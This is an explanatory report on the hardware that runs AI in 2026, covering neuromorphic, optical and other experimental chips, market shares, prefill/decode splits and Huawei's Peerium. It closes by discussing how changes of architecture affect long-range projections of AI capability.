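|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 0.99 | 1,772 | 42.2 |
| One H100 | 1 | 2.46 | 406 | 0.58 |
| One H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 3,347 | 4.8 |
| One L4, a low-power GPU | 64 | 46.3 | 1,381 | 19.2 |

The paper's main claims are that NorthPole was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as the GPU with the quickest response, an H100 serving one user, and responded 46.9 times as quickly as the most efficient GPU, an L4 serving 64 users. These are different GPUs, so NorthPole didn't beat either one by both margins. It was only 2.2 times as efficient as the L4. Against an H100 serving 16 users, which seems the fairest of these comparisons, it was nearly nine times as efficient and about five times as quick. That is still a large gain for a chip made with a much older process.

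The comparison may overstate the gain. NorthPole used 4-bit numbers for most of the model and 8-bit numbers for a few parts, while the GPUs used 16-bit numbers for everything except the weights, because Appuswamy and colleagues knew of no suitable 4-bit software. They also assumed that each GPU drew the same power however many users it served, which they acknowledge may underrate the GPUs. They counted the power drawn by the cards but not by the rest of the server.

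*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test of whole servers, which ran an 8-billion-weight model on 84 cards in six servers. The model matched the accuracy of its original 16-bit version on 19 benchmarks and produced a token every 2.8 milliseconds for each of 28 users. The servers drew 10 kilowatts, or about 1 joule per token. The earlier test implied 0.024 joules per token for a model more than a third the size.

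The cards use less than half of those 10 kilowatts, and the servers' processors, fans and other parts use the rest. Many cards are also idle. The model forms a chain of 81 stages, but the chip's memory has room for only 28 users' conversations of about 2,000 tokens. Each user has one token moving through the chain at a time, so at least 53 stages are waiting at any moment. Doubling the length of the conversations halves the number of users to 14.

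DeBole and colleagues don't compare this system with a GPU. In the earlier example, an Nvidia B200 serving 80 users could generate at most about 3,600 tokens a second from a model nearly nine times as large. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts, so each token would take about 0.5 joules. This is a theoretical best case, and each user would wait 22 milliseconds for a token, compared with 2.8 on NorthPole. But it suggests that NorthPole's clear advantage is speed for each user, and that its energy advantage depends on the size of the model and the number of users.

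### Intel's Loihi 2

Loihi 2, Intel's neuromorphic chip, has 120 small cores and saves energy when most of its artificial neurons are inactive. In an ordinary language model, most neurons are active, so Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, chose an unusual model in which nearly every weight matrix contains only a positive value, its negative and zero. The chip can then add and subtract instead of multiplying, and can skip the roughly one-third of weights that are zero.

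The model had 370 million weights and generated 41.5 tokens a second on 24 Loihi 2 chips, using 0.405 joules per token. A Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, ran a conventional model of similar size at about 15 tokens a second and 0.72 joules per token at best. So Loihi 2 was nearly three times as fast and used a little over half the energy per token.

Abreu and colleagues first measured one chip and multiplied the result to estimate that the full system would use 0.059 joules. The real 24-chip system used seven times as much, partly because of traffic between chips. That system also lacked the layers that turn words into numbers and back, which would need about seven more chips.

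The model adapted for Loihi 2 also gave worse answers. It averaged 39.8% across six language tests, while another conventional model, from the Qwen family, averaged 51.1%. The chip doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Qwen model was a third larger and was trained differently. But a buyer who wants the better answers would have to use the conventional model.

When generating text for one user, the same model used about 24 times as much energy on an H100 as on Loihi 2. When reading a 16,000-token prompt, however, the H100 used only a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2, because it could process many tokens together.

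Neuromorphic hardware is better suited to sensors that report only changes. *Breaking the memory wall* describes spiking networks that estimate motion from such a camera. One performed about as well as a conventional network with 48 times as many weights, and used roughly a tenth of the energy. Katti and colleagues also cite a Loihi-family chip that controlled an insect-sized drone in flight. They think robots and sensors are a more likely near-term market than data centres, where neuromorphic chips lack the software and the ability to serve large batches of users.

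### Computing with light

An optical processor can represent a number as the brightness of a beam. A modulator that lets through half of a beam with brightness 0.8 multiplies 0.8 by 0.5, giving 0.4. If a second beam with brightness 0.3 reaches the same detector, the detector adds the two and registers 0.7. Doing this arithmetic with light takes very little energy. But the machine also uses energy to convert the digital inputs to voltages, control the light with those voltages, detect the result and convert it back to digital numbers.

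In April 2025, two companies published papers in Nature on working processors that compute with light. Lightelligence's processor had more than 16,000 optical components, could multiply by a 64-by-64 matrix in a few nanoseconds, and solved optimisation problems. Lightmatter's processor showed that light can be accurate enough for real neural networks. It ran standard networks for recognising images, processing text and playing Atari games, with accuracy close to that of electronic chips. But the complete package had no advantage in energy. It did about 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or roughly 0.8 trillion per joule, while an H100 can do about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule.

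Neurophos, a startup in Texas, projects that its chip will perform 470 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second while drawing 1 to 2 kilowatts. According to Jacobs, in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*, converting signals between light and electronics would use most of the energy, and the optical core would use little. Making the core more efficient would therefore save almost no energy. The figures are still projections, and mass production is several years away.

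Q.ANT, a German company, has hardware in use but has published few useful comparisons. *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (Q.ANT, 2026) reports that the company's second-generation processor ran an image-recognition network 25 times as fast as its first-generation processor and used a sixth of the energy on typical tasks. In June, Q.ANT (2026) demonstrated an image generator and a model that predicts time series, and gave a target of a 30-fold energy saving for the optical circuit alone.

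In November 2026 Q.ANT showed a language model running partly on a new version of the processor and partly on an AMD GPU. The optical processor replaced one computationally intensive step in the attention mechanism with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Light suits this task because interference between waves can do the whole transform in one pass. The Russian news report *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* points out that Q.ANT gave no comparative figures for speed or energy, so the demonstration shows that the method works but not that it's better.

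Later that month Q.ANT began a trial in the data centres of the cloud company IONOS. Another Russian report, *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026), says computer models predict a four- to fivefold energy saving when optical processors work alongside CPUs and GPUs. Q.ANT's chief executive stressed that the company hasn't yet demonstrated this saving on real hardware. The predicted saving is much smaller than the 30-fold target, as one would expect when the calculation covers more of the system.

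### Superconducting, thermodynamic, quantum and living-neuron machines

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, so switching them can take very little energy, but they have to stay within a few degrees of absolute zero. In 2020 researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit microprocessor with more than 20,000 superconducting switches. They estimated that it would be about 80 times as energy-efficient as a comparable semiconductor chip, even counting the energy used for cooling. The technology still has far to go, since Intel's first commercial microprocessor also handled 4 bits at a time in 1971.

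**Thermodynamic computers** use random electrical noise in their calculations, and designers hope to use them for AI methods that need many random samples. A prototype from the company Normal Computing, published in 2025, had eight connected circuits. It drew samples from chosen probability distributions and inverted 8-by-8 matrices, a calculation any phone can do. Another company, Extropic, announced in 2025 that its design could generate simple images with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. It based this figure on a simulation of a future chip generating small pictures of clothes.

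Quantum computers have the strongest claim to doing something that conventional machines can't. In October 2025 Google reported that its Willow chip had calculated a property of a quantum system about 13,000 times as fast as a leading supercomputer could with the best known method. But the calculation was a physics problem and didn't involve a neural network. Running a language model on a quantum computer would be awkward, because the machine would have to load billions of ordinary numbers into its qubits before it could use them.

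In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners grew about 800,000 living human and mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. The cells kept the ball in play for longer after a few minutes of feedback. In 2023 a group at Indiana University used a small ball of human brain tissue to identify which of eight people was speaking, and reached about 78% accuracy with a conventional program interpreting the tissue's signals. Ordinary software does both tasks far better. These experiments show that living tissue can adapt to a task, but they provide little evidence about the resources needed to compute with it.

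### Why a working prototype may not be adopted

In-memory, neuromorphic and optical processors can all run trained neural networks, in some cases almost as accurately as ordinary software. Predicting that one of them will matter for AI therefore no longer depends on unproven physics. There is much less evidence for models as large as the ones people now use most, and for training, where none of these experiments offers a competitive alternative to GPUs.

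None of the experiments measured the price per token, the share of chips manufactured without faults, or the failure rate after three years in a data centre, and adoption depends on all three. Q.ANT says it could accept an order for 100,000 processors but isn't sure its suppliers could deliver them. Developers also choose which tasks to publish results for, and they have an incentive to choose ones that suit their chip.

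A prototype can perform well for years without becoming a product. IBM first published results for NorthPole in 2023 and still called it a research prototype two years later. TrueNorth, the neuromorphic chip that IBM unveiled in 2014, drew only 65 milliwatts, but Katti and colleagues report that it has reached end of life.

The whole-system gain also has to last until the product is released, while conventional chips keep improving. A modest gain over a current GPU, measured by an outsider on a complete server running a current model, would be more useful for forecasting adoption than a 478-fold gain on one part of one task.

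## The machines that run AI in 2026

The leading AI models of 2026 run on digital accelerators, not on the analogue, optical or spiking chips that laboratories have been testing. Most of these accelerators are Nvidia GPUs, and AMD sells competing ones. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. Peake reports that Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Amazon Trainium chips, which use systolic arrays as TPUs do, and that Cerebras's wafer-scale chips run models for OpenAI. The newest large design is Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, an inference accelerator that entered full production in August.

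### Each design's share of AI computing

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so the best figures are estimates from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides Nvidia's AI hardware revenue by an estimated price per chip. One check on those prices is a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that 4 million chips of the H100's generation brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. For TPUs, Epoch AI divides an estimate of what Google pays Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture, by a price per chip. It relies mainly on a company disclosure for Amazon and on outside analysts for Huawei.

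Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. A seventh-generation TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. The conversion suits training better than text generation, which depends more on memory speed.

In January 2026, Epoch AI put Nvidia's share of all AI computing power at over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Adding up its quarterly estimates for January to September 2024 gives a fuller, though older, breakdown of new chips:

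| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.09 million | 61% |
| Google | 0.45 million | 13% |
| Amazon | 0.40 million | 12% |
| AMD | 0.34 million | 10% |
| Huawei | 0.14 million | 4% |

Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, and its estimates for Amazon are the least certain. In January, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because of new information from Amazon, according to its *Changelog*. The same proportional cut would reduce Amazon's share in the table to about 9%.

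Google has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, which was twice the previous quarter's total. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for all its work at the end of 2025. Google may have gained less on Nvidia than this suggests, because Nvidia was between chip generations. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July.

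The mix of installed computing also differs from the mix that frontier developers use. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as mainly an Nvidia user, while Anthropic uses several designs. Besides Trainium, Anthropic has arranged to use up to a million TPUs and, according to eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips*, up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. A company that can run its models on three or four designs depends much less on the success of any one of them.

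Epoch AI's count leaves out Cerebras and Groq, so nobody outside those companies has a good figure for their share of dedicated AI computing power. That share is probably small, since Epoch AI believes the Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei chips it tracks make up the vast majority of the total.

### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A language model responds to a prompt in two stages. The first, prefill, processes the whole prompt at once and fills the key-value cache, a record of earlier tokens. The second, decode, generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

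Both stages use the same weights, but prefill spends most of its time on arithmetic, while decode spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on an Nvidia B200, suppose one user sends a 10,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. During prefill, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all 10,000 tokens, so fetching takes about 9 milliseconds and arithmetic about 0.3 seconds. During decode, the chip has to fetch every weight again for each token, so the answer takes nearly 9 seconds, although the arithmetic takes only about 0.03 seconds.

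Prefill therefore suits a chip with very fast arithmetic, such as a GPU, while decode suits one with very fast memory. Cerebras's WSE-3 chip has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of memory on a single wafer (Willison, 2024). The company's inference service, which opened in 2024, generated 450 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model, about four times the theoretical limit for one user on a single B200.

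The wafer gets this speed by giving up capacity. It has 44 GB of memory, while one B200 has 180 GB. Even at one byte per weight, a 70-billion-weight model doesn't fit on one wafer, so it has to be spread over several. The cache for a single conversation of 128,000 tokens would need another 42.9 GB, nearly a whole wafer's memory.

Software can reduce a GPU's disadvantage in decode. Batching helps, although each user then waits for the whole batch. In speculative decoding, which Peake also describes, a method that needs less compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass. If it accepts four, the chip has produced four tokens for about the memory traffic of one. Special decode machines are therefore most useful when customers will pay for faster answers than a well-run GPU can give.

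### Using different machines for the two stages

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced an agreement to assign the two stages to different machines. According to Cerebras, a request goes through the combined system as follows:

1. An Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, reads the prompt and builds the key-value cache.
2. Cerebras software running on the GPUs sends the cache over a network directly into the memory of a Cerebras CS-3, the computer built around the WSE-3.
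3. The CS-3 generates the answer.

Nvidia's Dynamo software schedules the work, and operators can move GPUs to other jobs when there are fewer prompts to read. The transfer in the second step takes extra time, about 0.9 seconds for a 42.9 GB cache over one 400-gigabit link, although a system can use several links at once. Nvidia and Cerebras expect to offer the service through Cerebras's cloud this year and have begun installing machines for customers. They promised more throughput per megawatt but gave no figure.

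In July, AMD (2026) announced a similar arrangement with Cerebras, in which AMD's Helios racks read the prompts and Cerebras's wafers generate the answers. Cerebras reports that the pair gives five times the throughput per megawatt. TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* explains that the baseline is a Cerebras system doing both stages alone. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the pair beats AMD's GPUs working alone, which is what most buyers would want to know.

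The fivefold gain suggests that the wafers are poorly suited to prefill. If they used the same energy per token for decode as before, prefill must have taken at least 80% of the Cerebras-only system's energy. But some of the gain may come from freeing the wafers to generate answers for more users. When the deal was announced, eWeek listed independent measurements of speed and energy use among the evidence still to come.

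Nvidia also has its own decode machine. In December 2025, it paid a reported $20 billion to license technology from the startup Groq and hire its leaders. *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the result, a rack of up to 256 Groq chips that take over decode from Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens a second on Gemma 4, a 31-billion-weight model, with a context of 100,000 tokens. A single B200 could not exceed about 260 tokens a second if it fetched all of those weights for every token.

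*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a machine that assigns prefill and decode to separate groups of the same Huawei processor, so splitting the stages doesn't require two kinds of chip. But the deals of 2026 show that buyers can combine different designs. Someone who asked in 2024 whether GPUs or wafer-scale chips would win the inference market would have missed the possibility that both could be used to produce a single answer.

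### Chips with one model built in

Taalas, a startup founded in Canada in 2023, has taken specialisation much further. Its HC1 chip has the weights of one model, Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, fixed in its circuits. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator and reports a speed of almost 17,000 tokens a second for each user. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives speeds for the same model of about 2,000 tokens a second on Cerebras's chip and about 600 on Groq's, before the new Nvidia version. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that the HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as Cerebras's chip and uses a tenth of the power.

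The customer can change the context length and add low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's style or teach it a narrow task. Any other change, such as installing a better model or correcting a fault in the original weights, requires a new chip, though the customer can use an adapter to work around a fault.

This matters because models go out of date quickly. Meta released this one in July 2024, 19 months before the HC1 appeared, and Willison (2026) infers that Taalas needs a long time to build a new model into a chip. Some of that time was probably spent developing the first chip, so later chips could take less time. Taalas also compressed the weights aggressively, to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and plans to use 4 bits in its next generation.

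A short useful life reduces the saving. If an ordinary accelerator lasts four years and customers want a given model for only one, a chip that costs a twentieth as much must be bought four times, so it costs a fifth as much over the four years. That would still be a good deal for a company with a simple, stable task, such as sorting messages. Frontier models are also too large for a single chip. At 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips, none of which could be used for its successor.

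### Why AI agents need ordinary CPUs

While Taalas is removing programmability, AI agents are increasing demand for CPUs, the most flexible chips. David Patterson, now at Google, said in a September 2026 keynote that the push to make AI complete tasks on its own is raising this demand (Saxena, 2026, *How Shifts in Computing from AI Are Changing Chip Architectures*).

Agents need CPUs because they use ordinary software. An agent fixing a bug generates tokens, searches files, edits the code, compiles it, runs the tests and generates more tokens. Compilers and test programs often have long chains of decisions and little regular arithmetic, so they would run badly on a GPU or a systolic array.

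Faster accelerators increase the share of an agent's time that is spent on CPU work. Suppose an agent spends 40 seconds generating tokens and 20 seconds running tests on a CPU. If a new accelerator generates tokens ten times as fast, the task takes 24 seconds instead of 60, and the CPU accounts for 83% of the time instead of a third. The accelerator can also serve ten times as many agents, which together need ten times as many CPUs. Someone who forecasts from accelerator speed alone would expect the task to take 6 seconds.

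Some machines use only CPUs even for AI. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* describes a Chinese machine with 20,480 CPUs and 2.4 million cores. China has built several CPU-only machines for AI and scientific work, largely because US export rules prevent it from buying enough GPUs. Physics gives little reason to choose CPUs for matrix multiplication, so politics affected the design.

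### Huawei's Peerium

Huawei announced its Peerium architecture on 17 September 2026 as a way to make a million processors work as one computer. An article on the Chinese news site ifeng reported that Peerium had broken through the von Neumann single-machine architecture. In English, Huawei (2026) said only that Peerium "extends" that architecture, but claimed that it breaks through "the Turing paradigm". Two weeks later, in a summary of a press meeting, Huawei said that Peerium extends the Turing paradigm too.

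The chief scientist of Huawei's chip division makes a more modest claim. Liao (2026), in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, names the design the "Nested Parallel von Neumann Architecture" and calls it "a continuation of von Neumann's idea, not a break from it". Liao describes three main changes:

- **Shared memory addresses.** A processor can read memory elsewhere in the machine with the same kind of instruction it uses for its own. Liao gives a round trip of about 100 nanoseconds, compared with tens of microseconds for conventional network messages.
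- **Equal devices.** In most AI servers, a CPU gives orders and accelerators carry them out. In Peerium, any processor, memory device or network card can start a transfer.
- **Nested synchronisation.** The design builds on a 1990 model by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, in which processors calculate separately, exchange results, and wait until all have finished before starting the next round. Peerium repeats this pattern at every scale. Chips that share one matrix multiplication exchange results many times per layer, while the whole machine does so only once per update of the weights.

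These changes are useful for a very large machine, but Peerium is still a von Neumann machine in the broad sense, because every processor runs a replaceable stored program. Like any laptop with two cores, it falls outside the strict sense. It can calculate only what a Turing machine can.

Peerium's processors share one set of memory addresses, so in that respect it resembles the 1945 design more than an ordinary cluster does. The von Neumann bottleneck remains, since a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second would go through about 300 cycles during a 100-nanosecond round trip to memory. Nested synchronisation limits the effect of that delay by keeping the most frequent exchanges between nearby chips, an approach broadly in line with Bilardi and Preparata's work on physical limits.

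Peerium's shared address space also has a precedent in CloudMatrix384, which had globally addressable memory and direct links between all its processors in 2025. The million-processor machine doesn't exist yet. Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 accelerator cards, and Liao's figure of under ten microseconds to synchronise a whole machine applies to one with just over 8,000 nodes. Huawei's existing data centres are also much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

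### How well the two senses fit

| Machine | Main job in AI | Departure from the strict sense | Fits the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Training and both stages of inference | Thousands of arithmetic units | Yes |
| TPU and Trainium | Training and both stages of inference | Systolic arrays reuse each fetched number | Yes, with their hosts |
| Cerebras CS-3 | Mostly decode, in the new pairings | Each core has its own memory | Yes |
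| Groq 3 LPX | Decode | Many chips with memory beside the arithmetic | Yes |
| Taalas HC1 | Inference with one model | Weights fixed in the circuits | No |
| Server CPU | Running agents' tools and directing accelerators | Several cores, with caches | Yes |
| Peerium | Mostly training | Very many processors | Yes |

The machines that run AI no longer follow the strict von Neumann design, and ordinary CPUs stopped following it long ago, but they are still digital stored-program machines. That is true of every design in Epoch AI's count.

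Most AI hardware also still has the von Neumann bottleneck. Cerebras and Groq make chips that keep memory next to the arithmetic units. Deployments in 2026 use these chips mainly for decode, because the bottleneck is worst there.

The HC1 is the clearest exception, and Q.ANT's optical processors, now on trial in a commercial data centre, are another. Neither has a measurable share of AI computing. Chips like the HC1 couldn't completely replace stored-program machines, however cheap they became, because training has to change the weights. Developers would still need programmable machines to train each new model before anyone could build it into a chip.

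## How a change of architecture alters projections of AI capability

A forecast that runs to 2035 or 2050 has to allow for machines that do almost no AI work today, or designs nobody has thought of yet. The effect such a machine would have on the forecast depends on which part of the calculation it changes and how fast the other parts are already growing.

### The effective-compute chain

Most projections that start from computing power multiply four quantities:

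effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × share of peak speed × algorithmic gain

Operations per dollar is the amount of computation a dollar would buy if chips always ran at peak speed. They achieve only a share of that speed because they spend time waiting for data. The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better methods have cut the computation needed for a given result since a base year. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, divides the calculation in much the same way but counts the share of peak speed as part of the price.

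Suppose a company spends $200 million on a training run. Its chips offer a peak of 10¹⁸ operations per dollar and run at 40% of that peak, and algorithms are three times as efficient as in the base year. The chips carry out 8 × 10²⁵ operations, equivalent to 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations with base-year algorithms. The forecaster then converts this effective compute into a capability, for example by estimating how much it would take to train a model that can do most jobs.

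A new architecture can change all four terms, and not always in the same direction:

- **Operations per dollar.** This is where most forecasters look for the effect of a new chip.
- **Share of peak speed.** The B200 in the earlier example used its arithmetic units about 0.4% of the time when it generated text for one user. A chip with a tenth of the B200's peak speed per dollar that kept its units busy 10% of the time would do nearly three times as much useful work per dollar. Judged by peak speed alone, it would look ten times worse.
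- **Algorithmic gain.** Researchers developed today's methods on GPUs and TPUs, so part of the gain may not carry over to a different machine. The language model adapted for Loihi 2, for example, scored well below a conventional one.
- **Spending.** Cheaper computation can attract more customers and therefore more investment. But a design that needs a new kind of factory may be unavailable in large numbers for years, however much money buyers have.

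Heim notes that Moore's law does not account for changes of architecture, such as the move from CPUs to GPUs, so spending does not explain all the growth in AI computing beyond that trend. He adopts a distinction between a fast lane, for applications with enough demand to justify specialised chips, and a slow lane, for those that must stay on general-purpose processors. Bitcoin mining moved to the fast lane years ago because it repeats one fixed calculation. In 2021 Heim expected AI to be in the fast lane too, but thought it might be too varied for chips as specialised as those used for Bitcoin mining.

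### Why "operations" is a poor unit

Muehlhauser warned in 2016 that operations per second is a very narrow measure of computing power, because a better algorithm or a more suitable chip can matter a lot without changing that number much.

The measure is unreliable even for ordinary digital chips. The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card at about 83 trillion operations a second for $1,600, which makes it the worst value of the four chips in its table. A commenter objected that this number covers only the card's general-purpose arithmetic units, while the H100's number covers its matrix units. Counted the same way as the H100, the RTX 4090 reaches 1,321 trillion, 16 times as many, and becomes the best value in the table by a wide margin.

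Less conventional machines raise harder problems:

- An operation on a noisy analogue in-memory array is worth less than a 16-bit multiplication, and how much less depends on the task.
- If 95% of a spiking chip's neurons are silent, a count that includes the calculations it skipped is 20 times as high as one that leaves them out.
- An optical processor can perform a Fourier transform in one pass. For 1,024 numbers, the direct digital method takes about a million multiplications, while the fast method that everyone uses takes about 5,000. A manufacturer could credit the optical chip with either number.

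Epoch AI avoids one of these problems by measuring chips in bit-operations, so an 8-bit operation counts for half as much as a 16-bit one. By this measure, performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and does roughly 200 times as much work. For machines that don't calculate with digital numbers, it is safer to compare the cost of finishing the same task to the same standard.

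### From brain equivalence to price curves

The oldest projections estimate how many operations a second a brain performs, then extend the trend in computing prices until a computer that fast becomes affordable. They don't specify a kind of computer. According to Muehlhauser, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 2009 that a brain-equivalent machine would cost $1,000 in 20 to 30 years. In 2015 the research project AI Impacts used a method associated with Moravec and found that such a machine was already available for about $3 an hour. These results are compatible, since $3 an hour adds up to about $26,000 a year, well above $1,000.

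The method is very sensitive to its estimate of the brain's computing power. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* estimates about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ signals a second by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 signals a second per connection. A commenter thought 10 signals a second or fewer was more realistic. Using 10 cuts the total 20-fold, which makes the projected date seven and a half years earlier at 49% growth a year. Muehlhauser gave such extrapolations very little weight, partly because most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main obstacle.

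Ray Kurzweil's version adds that the doubling time for calculations per dollar keeps shrinking, so his chart of them since 1900 bends upwards. The forum post extends the chart to 2023 and puts the doubling time at about 0.93 years, less than half of what most recent studies find. It argues that those studies measure only the GPU era, one of the S-shaped curves that make up the longer trend. Computation would become roughly 10 times cheaper between 2023 and 2030 on an ordinary exponential trend, but the post projects something closer to 1,000 times on Kurzweil's curve.

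The larger factor, 1,000, doesn't follow easily from the post's own doubling time. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a factor of about 180, and reaching 1,000 would need an average doubling time of 0.7 years. The post's author admitted fitting the curve by eye. A former chip designer replied that the data show a slowdown. Getting 100 times as much computation per dollar took 6 years from 1997, then 9 years, then 11. Epoch AI's figure of 49% growth a year gives a factor of 16 over seven years, much closer to the ordinary exponential projection.

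The post's author answered objections about the size of atoms by pointing out that price can fall without faster chips. One commenter cited reports that Nvidia's profit margins were 80 to 90% of the sale price, which would leave room for a tenfold price cut. Such a cut could happen only once. Another commenter noted that those margins leave out research costs, and that AMD, which made the chip at the end of the curve, had an operating profit of only $0.4 billion on sales of $23 billion.

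### Cotra's projection and the tournament

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, often called *Bio Anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Heim, the report assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and that progress levels off after a millionfold improvement. At a constant pace, that improvement would take about 50 years.

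Cotra allowed for changes in design. Heim breaks down a possible 144-fold improvement over about 20 years into a factor of 3 from better transistors, a factor of 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and three factors of 2 from longer production runs and lower margins. The last three require a stable design, which lets manufacturers spread their costs over more chips and keep lowering prices after performance stops improving.

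The factor of 6 combines a factor of 2 from using 8-bit numbers with a factor of 3 from keeping memory closer to the arithmetic. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasoning that communication accounted for 70 to 80% of the cost of a GPU. Reducing the cost of communication to that of arithmetic would make a GPU only 1.7 to 2.5 times cheaper, so 3 looks slightly optimistic. Cotra also thought that if optical computing or some other exotic hardware succeeded, prices would eventually fall below the assumed limit, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, but the main calculation leaves this out.

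In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, forecast some of the same inputs. Their median forecasts implied that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. At that rate, computation would become about 80 times cheaper from 2024 to 2050, compared with about 1,350 times at Cotra's rate. Hadshar attributes the long-run gap mostly to different views on whether technologies such as optical computing will substantially cut prices.

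The wording of the question may also have mattered. The question was about the lowest price on a "widely-used processor", so a new design would count only after many people had bought it. One argument for slower progress was that designers might stop raising arithmetic speed and improve memory instead, which could make AI cheaper without changing the answer.

Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI when it uses the superforecasters' inputs, instead of 2050. Hardware accounts for only part of this delay. Hadshar attributes the largest part of the difference to spending on the largest training run, which the superforecasters expected to double every 8.4 years and Cotra every 2.5. By 2023, both hardware forecasts were already too pessimistic, and the superforecasters' forecast was further off.

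Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's forecasts with what happened from 2020 to 2025. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation. But effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold, mainly because algorithms improved about threefold a year instead of about 1.3-fold. Over five years, the error in algorithmic progress compounds to a factor of 65. Missing a tenfold improvement in chips over the same period would have been a much smaller error.

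### Projections from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress" and extends present trends, so its projections don't require a new kind of machine. Epoch AI's older interactive Direct Approach model lets users adjust four inputs: investment, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress, and the computation a transformative model would require. Epoch AI describes it as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation would predict. Users can represent a new architecture by raising hardware price-performance, but the model has no separate input for AI that designs chips.

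*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers three ways AI could speed up its own development: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building more chips. Software can improve fastest because it doesn't have to be manufactured, while better chips have to be made in a factory and more chips may require new factories.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on efficiency and removes hardware gains from price data before using the data. Its preferred estimate is that the algorithms behind inference improve 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. It gives this estimate half the weight and divides the rest equally among three others.

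| Projection | Treatment of hardware | Does AI speed up chip design? |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Extends the price trend, whatever the machine | No |
| Kurzweil | Assumes new kinds of hardware keep the curve bending upwards | Implied, since better tools help to build the next generation |
| Cotra | Prices halve every 2.5 years, up to a ceiling; specialised chips included | No |
| Tournament superforecasters | Prices halve every 4.1 years | Not separately |
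| Epoch AI's interactive model | One adjustable rate | Not separately |
| *AI in 2030* | Present trends continue | Not needed |
| Davidson and colleagues | Chips improve through feedback from AI | Yes |

### How much AI could speed up chip design

AI already makes small contributions to chip design. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had included the change in a forthcoming TPU.

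Manufacturing limits how much AI can speed up hardware progress by shortening chip design. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 24 months, half for design and half for manufacturing, testing and installation, and improves performance per dollar 2.2-fold, or 49% a year. If AI cuts design from 12 months to 3, a generation takes 15 months and the yearly gain rises to about 89%. If design took no time at all, the gain would be about 120%. To exceed that, AI would have to make each generation better or shorten the other 12 months.

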